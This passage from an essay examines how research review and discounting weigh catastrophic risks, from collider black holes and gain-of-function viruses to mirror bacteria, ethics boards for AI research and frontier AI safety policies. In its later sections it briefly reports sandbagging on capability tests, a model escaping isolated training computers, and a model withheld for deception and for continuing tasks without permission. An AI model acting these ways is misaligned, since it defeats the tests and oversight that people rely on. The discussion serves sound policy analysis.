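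After Kent's criticism, the reviewers refined their calculations, removed the reassuring phrases and added a statement that they would not judge what was acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the strength of the first version, and he knew of no new request for authorisation.

For a stricter standard, Kent turned to British policy on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. Applying that policy consistently to the death of the whole population would mean keeping the yearly risk below about 1 in 10^15. That calculation leaves out later generations. If Earth could support 10 billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lived for a century, extinction would prevent 10^17 lives. Counting those lives fully, as Kent favoured, would tighten the limit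 to 1 in 10^22.

That last step depends almost entirely on not discounting. About 100 million future lives would begin each year, and at a discount rate of 1 per cent, a billion years of such lives would count as only about 10 billion present lives. A rate that barely affects the next decade's harms therefore removes nearly all of the ten-million-fold difference.

Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction would be acceptable if it was smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly 1 in a billion a year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die naturally. He is right, because the natural risk exists whether or not the collider runs.

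A better objection to Kent is that he left out most of the benefits. He accepted that basic physics might one day contribute to a discovery that saved many lives, and that this could in principle offset a small risk. But anyone who relies on that benefit has to argue that the risk is worth taking, and the laboratory had instead told the public that the risk was negligible.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

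The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN revived the dispute. Physicists published no odds of a black-hole disaster there. However, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the people who wrote the collider's safety analysis spoke at a conference of probabilities below 1 in 10^40, but an estimate that small is only as reliable as the argument behind it.

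Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this point into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report estimates only the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that chance is 1 in a billion, the chance that the argument is flawed is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. With the 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the expected deaths rise from about 6.5 to about 6,500.

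Flaws in scientific work are common enough to affect estimates of very small risks. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The strangelet analysis by Dar and his co-authors had around 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give about a 0.3 per cent chance of error overall, far above the risk that Dar's team calculated. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had left one reaction out of their model.

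The RHIC safety case had a flaw too. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that we could not have observed the destruction of our own planet. Even if colliding particles often destroyed planets, the few surviving observers would all have a long record of safety behind them. Allowing for this effect, Tegmark and Bostrom estimated the risk at below 1 in a trillion a year.

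Ord and colleagues argue that when the estimated probability of a catastrophe is almost zero, more uncertainty can raise it but can hardly lower it. They also say their reasoning would not forbid dropping a pencil, because not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world.

The weak point is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is. If it were 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, the total risk would stay at about 1 in a billion, however often physicists made mistakes. A flaw in a safety argument isn't evidence of danger, and when Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the RHIC argument, the upper limit on the risk fell. Reviewers therefore need to ask what other reasons they would have to expect safety if the main argument failed.

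The LHC's defenders gave several reasons to think that black holes would not be a danger. Any black hole should evaporate at once. If it didn't, theory suggests it could not shed its electric charge, so the Earth would already have trapped similar black holes made by cosmic rays, and survived. If both ideas were wrong, a black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this layered case but thought it insufficient. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw in the case was 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They wanted people from outside physics to help estimate these figures, and one team to attack the safety case while another defended it.

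### Research that makes germs more dangerous

Nobody doubts that a pathogen could cause a catastrophe. Gain-of-function research includes experiments that are meant or likely to make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease, usually to prepare for natural outbreaks. In 2012, two teams each reported making a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. In 2014, after several accidents in government laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for such work on influenza and the coronavirus diseases SARS and MERS, and ordered a study of its risks and benefits.

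Two early estimates of the danger differed by a factor of more than three million, though both started from the same records of laboratory infections. Selgelid (2016) quotes them in *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis for the National Institutes of Health. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance of causing a pandemic at 0.01 to 0.1 per cent for each laboratory in each year, and the expected harm at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret studies, allowed for his laboratory's special precautions and calculated that it would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years. The choice of expert would therefore matter far more than any plausible discount rate.

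The government's advisers asked the contractor, Gryphon Scientific, to assess accidents, theft and terrorism, and the danger that someone would use published findings to do harm. An IRB following the long-range effects clause would have to ignore that last danger. Gryphon's 2016 report mostly compared the risks of different experiments. In a 2017 article on cost-effective biosecurity, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie drew from the report a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent yearly chance that an accident in American research of this kind would start a global pandemic. If the pandemic killed 10 million people, that would mean 200 to 10,000 expected deaths a year.

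Gryphon lacked the data to quantify many of the benefits and assessed them only in words, so a reader could see how many people the research might kill but not how many it might save. Some critics doubted that findings in ferrets would apply to people and therefore help with vaccines. Two defenders of the research replied that if the findings didn't apply to people, the new viruses were also less likely to be dangerous to them. Reviewers who lower their estimate of either the benefits or the risks because of this doubt should lower the other too.

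Selgelid uses an invented example to show how close the balance could be. Without the research, there is a 10 per cent chance of a natural pandemic that kills 100 million people, so the expected toll is 10 million. With the research, better control measures reduce the expected toll of natural pandemics to 7 million, but accidents and misuse add 2.66 million, for a total of 9.66 million. Someone who minimises expected deaths would therefore go ahead, while someone who chooses the option with the least bad worst case would refuse, because the laboratory might release a strain that killed 2.5 billion.

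He also asks what discount rate, if any, should apply when research brings danger now and benefits later, but leaves the question open. In his example, the rate could determine whether the benefits outweigh the harm. Suppose the accidental deaths would occur immediately and the natural deaths some years later. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a gap of just over four years makes the 3 million lives saved worth less than the 2.66 million lost. At 1 per cent, the gap must be about 12 years. Discounting can therefore weaken or strengthen the case for dangerous research, depending on whether the harm or the benefit comes first.

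Selgelid ends with eight considerations, including the importance of the question, the availability of safer methods, fairness to those at risk and acceptance by other countries. He uses them to place a study on a scale from more to less acceptable, without a cut-off. The list helps reviewers notice what they have left out, but two committees could weigh the considerations differently and reach opposite verdicts.

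In December 2017 the US government lifted the pause and set up a special review for work expected to produce enhanced pandemic germs. Reviewers had to decide whether the benefits to society justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question, so in principle they counted harm to the public in full. A broader policy followed in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days, and meanwhile to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at home and end support for it in certain other countries. During a suspension, the danger gets more than full weight, because even unusually large benefits can't outweigh it.

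### Putting a price on the risk

Sebastian Farquhar, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Andrew Snyder-Beattie proposed in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (2017) that whoever pays for dangerous research should also pay for the risk to everyone else. A funder could have experts estimate the expected damage and add it to the cost of the grant, or require the laboratory to buy liability insurance priced by insurers. Researchers would then have a reason to choose safer methods, since these would cost less.

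If officials valued each life at $10 million, the hypothetical study, with its 10 expected deaths, would carry a charge of $100 million. The funder would have to decide openly whether the results were worth that much. This counts the harm fully, provided the harm is estimated honestly and the charge isn't discounted.

Insurance could reintroduce discounting, because an insurer that expected to pay in 50 years could set aside far less now. The bill for 100,000 deaths would be $1 trillion, more than an insurer could be expected to pay, so its premium would reflect only the much smaller amount it could lose before going bankrupt. The government could cover the excess, but it would have to charge for doing so, or researchers would pay least for the largest harms.

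### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would be built from the opposite forms. Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists, some of whom had hoped to make one, published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in *Science* in December 2024. They warned that mirror bacteria should not be created unless compelling new evidence showed that it would be safe.

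The 2024 paper "Confronting risks of mirror life" considered bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. It warned that the defences of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such bacteria, and that they might have few natural enemies. If they escaped and spread, they might cause lethal infections in many species, and people might have no way to remove them from the environment. The paper estimated that their creation was at least a decade away, but asked funders to refuse to support it now. It didn't oppose work on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs.

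Sceptics replied that a mirror bacterium might starve, because most of the food in nature has the wrong handedness. This makes a disaster less likely but doesn't rule it out, since some nutrients have no handedness. Others thought it was premature to restrict research because of an organism that was still far from being made, and feared that the restrictions would spread to useful chemistry.

Delay is a poor reason to dismiss the danger of a living mirror bacterium. Its special benefits would have to wait until someone made one too, so a discount rate reduces the benefits and the danger by a similar amount. Stopping early would also disrupt little, because few careers and little money depend on the project yet. Scientists can resume the work if the fears prove groundless, but they may be unable to recall an organism that has escaped.

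The 38 scientists had no well-supported probability for the disaster. They gave it full weight because they could describe how it might happen, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to go ahead. It would be unreasonable to require such proof for every imaginable danger, but here specialists in the field gave the warning, and heeding it mainly meant giving up one avoidable project. In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms, though its recommendations do not bind laboratories.

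### Whether faster science is worth its biological risks

These reviews concerned particular experiments. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether speeding up science as a whole does more good than harm if it also hastens a "time of perils" in which small groups can engineer deadly viruses. His model compares the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year.

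He starts with a simplified story. A parent knows that the time of perils will begin when her child is born, and can delay it a year by pausing science. Without the pause, the child faces an extra year of danger, and if the child dies, the grandchild will never be born. But a year of science makes the grandchild's life about 0.125 per cent better through higher income and 0.261 per cent better through longer life. If both descendants count equally, the pause is worthwhile only if the danger kills more than about 0.19 per cent of people a year.

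Discounting lowers that threshold, because only the grandchild enjoys the gains. If the parent gives the grandchild half as much weight as the child, the threshold falls to about 0.13 per cent.

Clancy estimated the size of the danger from a forecasting tournament in which specialists debated with "superforecasters", people with a good record in predicting near-term events. The answers of the 14 biosecurity experts implied that the time of perils would add 0.0385 percentage points to everyone's yearly risk of death, and those of the superforecasters implied 0.0021. Even on the experts' figure, the parent should let science continue unless she gives the grandchild less than about a ninth of the child's weight. If the two are born 30 years apart, a weight that low means a discount rate of more than 7 per cent a year.

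The full model assumes that the perils begin in 15 years, while the benefits of today's science take 74 years to reach the average person, with 20 years to become technology and 54 to spread around the world. Clancy sees little ethical reason to discount future people, but he applies a yearly rate of 2 per cent because the world may change so much that past trends no longer hold. Most of that 2 per cent is the chance of transformative AI, and the rest allows for extinction from other causes and a major economic break.

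The results below are from the version with the more realistic account of health. The return is the benefit of a dollar spent on science divided by the benefit of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

| Forecast | Added yearly risk of death | Return on science |
|---|---|---|
| No time of perils | 0% | 69 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 68 |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 48 |
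| Break-even | 0.13% | 0 |

At 2 per cent a year, an effect 15 years away keeps about 74 per cent of its weight and one 74 years away about 22 per cent. The discount therefore weakens the case for science, and Clancy chose it partly to be generous to the case for a pause. Continuing science is still much better than pausing it on either forecast.

Including extinction changes the comparison, because extinction would also destroy any future beyond the period the model can describe. Clancy expresses the value of that later future in years of the whole world's present wellbeing. The experts forecast an extinction risk of about 1 in 4,400 a year, and at that risk a pause is better if the later future is worth more than 95 such years. The superforecasters forecast a risk of about 1 in 625,000 a year, which raises the threshold to about 19,000 years.

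Discounting now strengthens the case for continuing science. A world that stayed as it is for ever would be worth about 100 years of present wellbeing at a pure time preference of 1 per cent, and 50 years at 2 per cent. On the experts' forecast, a pause is therefore just worthwhile at 1 per cent but not at 2 per cent. On the superforecasters' forecast, it is worthwhile only at rates below about 0.005 per cent. These results are rough, because the same rate would also shrink the other effects in the model.

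Readers of Clancy's online summary, *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, objected to constant discounting over very long periods. One argued that we are hardly more uncertain about effects in 1,000,010 years than in 1,000,000, so uncertainty can't justify taking off the same percentage every year. Another pointed out that extinction has unusually predictable effects, since we can be fairly confident that there will still be no people long afterwards. Defenders of the method replied that we know almost nothing about how present choices will affect the distant future. That is a fair reason to ignore most distant effects, but a weaker reason to ignore extinction. The paper partly avoids the problem by giving the later future a separate value, which readers can set as high as they like.

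Clancy thinks faster science is very unlikely to be harmful overall. He trusts the lower forecasts more, and thinks science may produce defences sooner. He also suspects the dangerous knowledge may arrive whatever happens to scientific institutions, in which case a pause would give up the benefits without preventing the harm. But he doesn't treat the danger as negligible, and recommends working both to speed up science and to reduce the risks of new technology.

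## Who reviews AI research for wider and later harms

Clancy discounts the future mainly because AI may transform the world. If he is right that it may, AI research could have larger and later effects than almost anything an ethics committee reviews, yet American committees seldom examine it. Universities and conferences have tried other kinds of review, while the companies that train the most capable models mostly review their own work.

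### Why IRBs see so little AI research

Researchers who serve volunteers a meal in front of a television to see how it affects their appetite are doing research on human subjects. But if they train an algorithm to predict how much people will eat, using old records with the names removed, an institutional review board (IRB) may conclude that the project has no human subjects. Iris Jenkins, who directs research integrity at Virginia Tech, described these cases at a workshop held by OHRP, the US office that oversees IRBs. OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024) summarises the workshop.

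Elisa Hurley, the executive director of the research ethics association PRIM&R, gave three reasons for the gap in PRIM&R's *AI and the “downstream” risks of research*. First, companies own much of the data, and many of these companies aren't covered by the federal rules. Second, much of the data is public or has no names attached. Third, the people most at risk are usually those the system is later used on, not those whose data trained it. A company that trains a language model on public web pages with its own money escapes review for all three reasons.

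According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the federal rules still don't cover research on information and tissue samples that don't readily identify anyone, although advances in AI have again raised doubts about whether the rules protect people well enough.

In *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), the US advisory committee SACHRP found that an AI study would still need a review board's active oversight only if the researchers used private information from people they could readily identify and no other privacy law, such as the one on medical records, already covered the data. Even then, a board would probably class the study as minimal risk, give it a faster review and waive consent. The committee concluded that much AI research complies with the rules without necessarily protecting people adequately, because the exemptions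 predate tools that can identify someone by combining several anonymous datasets.

Some projects that do involve participants also go unreviewed. Kevin McKee, a scientist at Google DeepMind, told the OHRP workshop that IRBs review surprisingly few AI studies with participants. Another speaker, Eric Mah, worried about adding to the work of overburdened boards that may not understand the technology. A few institutions require much more than the federal rules do. Marymount University's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* requires IRB review of all research using AI, with or without human subjects, though most projects may then qualify for an exemption.

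### The long-range effects clause applied to algorithms

When an AI study does reach a board, the long-range effects clause excludes from review many of the harms that critics of AI care about. SACHRP expected most IRBs to read the clause as ruling out protection against harm to groups from profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias.

Hurley describes an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to decide which patients would benefit from more intensive care. Its designers measured medical need by past spending. Black patients had less money and less access to care, so less had been spent on them, and the algorithm rated their needs too low. Ziad Obermeyer and his colleagues exposed the problem in 2019. A board that followed the clause while reviewing a similar algorithm would count the benefit of directing care to patients who need it, but not the harm to patients the algorithm overlooked.

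That harm would begin as soon as a hospital used the algorithm, and the developers could look for it beforehand by comparing spending with measures of illness. Neither delay nor weak evidence could therefore justify leaving it out. The clause excludes it only because it comes from applying the results.

A board might avoid the clause by treating bias as a scientific flaw. An algorithm that misjudges a large group of patients produces less important knowledge, and boards must weigh that importance. But this wouldn't help with a tool that becomes more dangerous as it becomes more accurate. In 2017, researchers claimed that an algorithm could recognise people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, and critics feared that repressive governments would use such a tool.

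SACHRP objected that research may bring both benefits and harms that reach everyone, but the regulations let review boards consider only the benefits of this kind. It thought many of these harms were too widespread for any one institution to handle, and asked the health department to weigh benefits and harms to groups when deciding which AI projects to fund.

On 31 March 2025, HHS terminated the committee that had given this advice. OHRP has also lost staff, including its director, according to Report on Research Compliance's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* (2026). The successor body's first project concerns institutions that stop voluntarily applying the federal rules to research without federal money. If a university does this, its AI projects funded by companies or donors could lose even the limited review they now get.

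Newer guidance mostly helps boards with the risks they already consider. The University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies*, for instance, covers privacy, accuracy and bias when researchers use AI in a human study. Eto, Miller and Lifson (2026) propose matching the depth of review to a health project's stage and its possible effects on people. That could help a board direct its attention, but it wouldn't change the clause.

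### Stanford ties review to money

Stanford University created a separate panel, the Ethics and Society Review, to review research for harms to society. Margaret Levi, one of its designers, said in Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed* that the law prohibits IRBs from considering the downstream consequences of research. This slightly overstates the restriction, since the clause only stops IRBs from counting these effects as risks, but it explains why she and her colleagues created the panel.

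Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how it works. Researchers who apply for money from a large AI institute at the university attach a short statement of the main risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. The instructions tell them to consider what would happen if somebody else built on the work or a company copied it, the kinds of effects that the federal clause excludes.

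The institute first judges scientific merit and sends the panel only the proposals it would like to fund. Panel members come from departments including computer science, medicine, philosophy, history and sociology. At least two members read each proposal, one from the project's broad field and one with a different perspective. Each writes comments and rates their level of concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying or difficult projects. The panel recommends some proposals for funding at once and asks the other teams to respond to its concerns.

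The institute won't release the money until this process is complete. The panel can recommend refusing a grant, but the institute makes the final decision.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six teams seeking large grants and from 10 of the 35 seeking small ones, and it eventually supported every project. In a survey of the small-grant teams, 58 per cent of researchers said the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again.

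The changes varied in strength. One team planned an AI tutor that would learn to keep students engaged over the long term. The panel pointed out that the tutor might concentrate on the students most likely to stay and neglect those at risk of dropping out, so the team agreed to work with experts in educational equity and to test the tutor with diverse groups. Another team was developing a sensor to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to watch staff. The team promised to explain in every paper why the privacy protections matter, but an employer could ignore that advice.

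The survey is weak evidence that the review prevents harm. Only 23 of 35 lead researchers responded, nobody had measured their attitudes beforehand, and a few said they had applied partly because of the review. A change in design also doesn't show that the finished technology hurt fewer people. The panel supported all 41 projects, which could mean that it negotiated well or that it was reluctant to refuse its colleagues.

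At first, many applicants named a possible harm and then argued that it was unlikely. The organisers responded by making the second half of the statement mandatory, so that applicants had to reduce the harm and could not conveniently discount it. Likelihood still matters, however, when a panel decides where to focus its effort. Researchers using AI to analyse remote-sensing data argued that their project would add little danger because authoritarian states already had the resources to collect the data needed for surveillance models. They were right to compare the project with what those states could already do, but the panel reasonably replied that their argument depended on an assumption about which data such states would prefer.

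The Stanford process therefore doesn't exclude late harms or apply a discount rate to them. But it also doesn't require applicants or panel members to estimate probabilities, so it offers little help in weighing a tiny chance of an enormous disaster.

These results come from 2020 and 2021, when the AI systems under review were far less capable than today's. Support for the idea continued after the pilot. SACHRP listed the Stanford review among its useful resources in 2022. Waeiss and Levi, who had both helped develop the review, still wanted peers to question researchers before funding arrives when they wrote their 2025 editorial on group harm. But the method depends on researchers needing the grant, so it gives a university no leverage over a company that pays for its own work.

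### What authors write when a conference asks

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in AI, tried to reach both company and university researchers. In 2020 it required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, good and bad, including "future societal consequences". Researchers with very theoretical papers could say that the question did not apply. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) compares this requirement with other kinds of review.

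Authors were supposed to discuss late and speculative harms, but these harms had little direct effect on decisions. The conference said it would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement. Reviewers could separately flag ethical problems, and the organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data.

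The timing also made it harder to prevent harm. An IRB reviews a plan before the work begins, but NeurIPS authors submit finished research. By the time a reviewer can stop the conference from publishing a dangerous method, someone has already developed it.

An earlier experiment in nanoscience suggests that researchers may not identify long-term harms even when asked to. A British research funder told grant applicants to list any possible environmental, health, social or other impacts of their innovations. Very few discussed the environment, and none discussed future effects on society. Most wrote about smaller risks such as laboratory safety, and some later said they felt "out of their depth". Applicants who considered wider effects in more detail had involved specialists from other disciplines.

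AI researchers may have done better, since NeurIPS asked them directly about effects on society, but several of the conference's referees complained about the quality of the statements. Prunkl and colleagues also warned that a superficial statement could make readers feel safer than they should. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that asks authors whether they have discussed possible negative effects on society. A checklist makes omissions easier to spot, but authors can still complete it without knowing how to assess a harm decades away. At the OHRP workshop in 2024, Jessica Vitak, who studies the ethics of technology, said that many authors still didn't know how to reflect on downstream consequences.

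### How a company decides whether to go ahead

The most capable models come from companies that need neither an IRB's approval nor a university's grant. Many have adopted frontier safety policies, which set out how they will keep risks from developing and releasing advanced models at an acceptable level. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, counts twelve such policies and says METR introduced the idea in 2023. Companies usually test a model during training, before release and afterwards.

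OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set out its version in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A danger must meet five criteria before the company tracks it with established tests and safeguards. Each criterion leaves something out:

| Criterion | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Dangers that nobody can credibly explain |
| Measurable | Dangers whose approach nobody can test for |
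| Severe | Limited harms |
| Net new | Dangers that would exist anyway |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harms that build up slowly and can still be put right |

Three kinds of capability qualified: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and improving AI itself. OpenAI put others, such as a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, into "research categories" while it worked on ways to test for them. It handles persuasion outside the framework, partly by restricting political uses of its products.

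None of the criteria discounts a harm for being far in the future. A late but irreversible disaster could meet all five. Speculative harms are less likely to qualify, because a danger can be plausible and enormous before anyone knows how to measure it. Studying such a danger is better than ignoring it, but study alone doesn't stop a release.

For the dangers it tracks, OpenAI requires safeguards once a model reaches a set level. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, where a model could create unprecedented ways of causing severe harm, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

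Unlike a discount, a trigger postpones action without reducing the importance of the harm. If a model can't yet help anyone build a weapon, the company can wait and act when tests show that it can. This makes sense if the tests give enough warning. But one of OpenAI's own research categories is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it could. A model that sandbagged during a test could cross a threshold without anyone noticing.

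Triggers can also miss risks that add up, as when a hundred boards each ignore a small danger. If a company releases 20 models that each fall just below a threshold, none requires extra safeguards, however large their combined risk. But if the people assessing a model want to release it, they will find it harder to argue their way around a clear threshold than to adjust an estimate of expected harm.

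In August 2026 OpenAI acted on such a trigger after deciding that models called Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it paused many Astra projects until they could meet stricter security standards. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on hold while smaller runs provided more evidence about the model's behaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports significant costs and delays to the company's research. The framework therefore affected training as well as release, though a recent security incident had also put pressure on the company.

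### Who has the final say

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders. In an American university, by contrast, officials can't authorise a study that the IRB has rejected. OpenAI's advisers probably understand its models much better than an IRB would, but they can't overrule the leaders, who are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

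The framework also lets a competitor's conduct affect the standard. In a passage quoted by AiNews, OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to check rigorously first. If both models offer the same dangerous help, the rival's release reduces the harm that OpenAI's own release would add, but some added harm remains if OpenAI's model is cheaper, more capable or available to more people.

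In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The framework's risk assessments cover released models and, in some cases, models in internal use that might evade human oversight. OpenAI continued to base its most serious decisions on a separate document, the Preparedness Framework. By August, however, the company was rewriting that document because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first drafted years earlier, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes.

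Outside evaluators could make these decisions less dependent on a company's own judgement. In three policies that METR compared, the companies said they intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards, which is weaker than giving an outsider the power to stop a run. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Shared standards would make it harder for one company to gain by being careless, but a body created by the developers would not be fully independent of them.

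### Safety cases before training

Tests can reveal a model's dangerous abilities, but a model that passes them may still be unsafe. To show that a system is safe, some engineers use a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

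Threshold rules and safety cases treat missing evidence differently. Suppose nobody knows whether a company's new model could escape from the isolated computers on which it will train. Under a threshold rule, the company may go ahead until a test shows that the model is dangerous. If the company needs a safety case, it has to explain before training why an escape is sufficiently unlikely or why an escaped model could do little damage. A speculative harm can then delay training. The company still has to decide how strong the argument must be, and reviewers may miss a danger that the company never considered.

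On 29 September 2026, after a series of security incidents, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that pointed towards such a system. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises them. Developers would discourage bad behaviour during training, isolate the models, and monitor them closely enough to pause a run before it did harm. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring new complexity. The guidelines didn't cover the use or release of finished models, and the company was still working on a framework to set them down formally.

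OpenAI had gone further by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), introducing safety cases and requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company said that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these judgements and the board's committee may oversee them, so the description allows some decisions to go ahead without either.

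OpenAI had also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for reasons outside its three tracked categories. The model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and more inclined to continue a task without asking permission, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes. This suggests that dangers without a formal threshold can still stop a release, although the decision depends more on the judgement of the people in charge.

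AI systems might one day improve their successors without human involvement. OpenAI has proposed a condition for pursuing this, rather than a measured threshold. In a September post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company said that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely", and that the choice should also depend on informed democratic decisions. This condition gives full weight to a harm that isn't yet possible, but it will protect people only if somebody outside the company can tell whether it has been met.

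OpenAI's latest proposal has the same difficulty. InfoCom reported on 1 December in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that OpenAI's leaders want common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would require companies to prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The limits would be part of shared safety standards and could change as confidence in safety methods grew. OpenAI says society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence. To cross the first limit, companies would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what a model was doing.

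OpenAI suggests setting the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that different laboratories' scores are hard to compare, and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without appearing to cross a limit, though other tests might reveal the improvement. Outsiders also can't verify the perplexity scores that OpenAI has published. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

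## Whether the arguments hold for catastrophic risks from advanced AI

Some researchers fear that people could lose control of an advanced AI system, or that someone could use one to build a weapon that killed billions. They call such a danger existential if it could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The harm may be decades away, the evidence for it is indirect, and the risk falls on everyone in the world, so all three usual reasons for discounting seem to apply.

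### How soon it could happen

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, partly because they are forecasting different things. METR measures progress by how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks of at least 16 hours. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that this length was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. If that continued, which it may not, then by the second half of 2028 models would complete tasks that take a person a working year (2,000 hours).

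*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence: AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

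These are forecasts of ability, and a catastrophe could come sooner, much later or never. But they suggest a delay of between a few years and a few decades. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, a harm keeps about 91 per cent of its weight after 5 years and 61 per cent after 25. Suppose that training a particular model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive. The expected harm is 8 million deaths, which 25 years of discounting at 2 per cent reduces to 4.9 million. At 7 per cent, the highest of the official American rates, it is about 1.5 million.

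### The people who would never be born

The discount rate matters much more for later generations, as it did in Kent's calculation for the collider. If births continue at about 130 million a year, all future lives together count for as much as 130 billion present lives at a rate of 0.1 per cent, but only about 6.5 billion at 2 per cent, which is fewer than the number of people alive today.

A reviewer can ignore later generations and still have a strong reason to prevent a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on reducing catastrophic risk. They think democratic governments can't rely on the argument from future generations, because it would also justify demanding extreme sacrifices from people alive now to reduce the risk.

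In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. American officials value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. His conclusion depends on whether the money would reduce the risk, which is harder to establish for AI than for a familiar disease.

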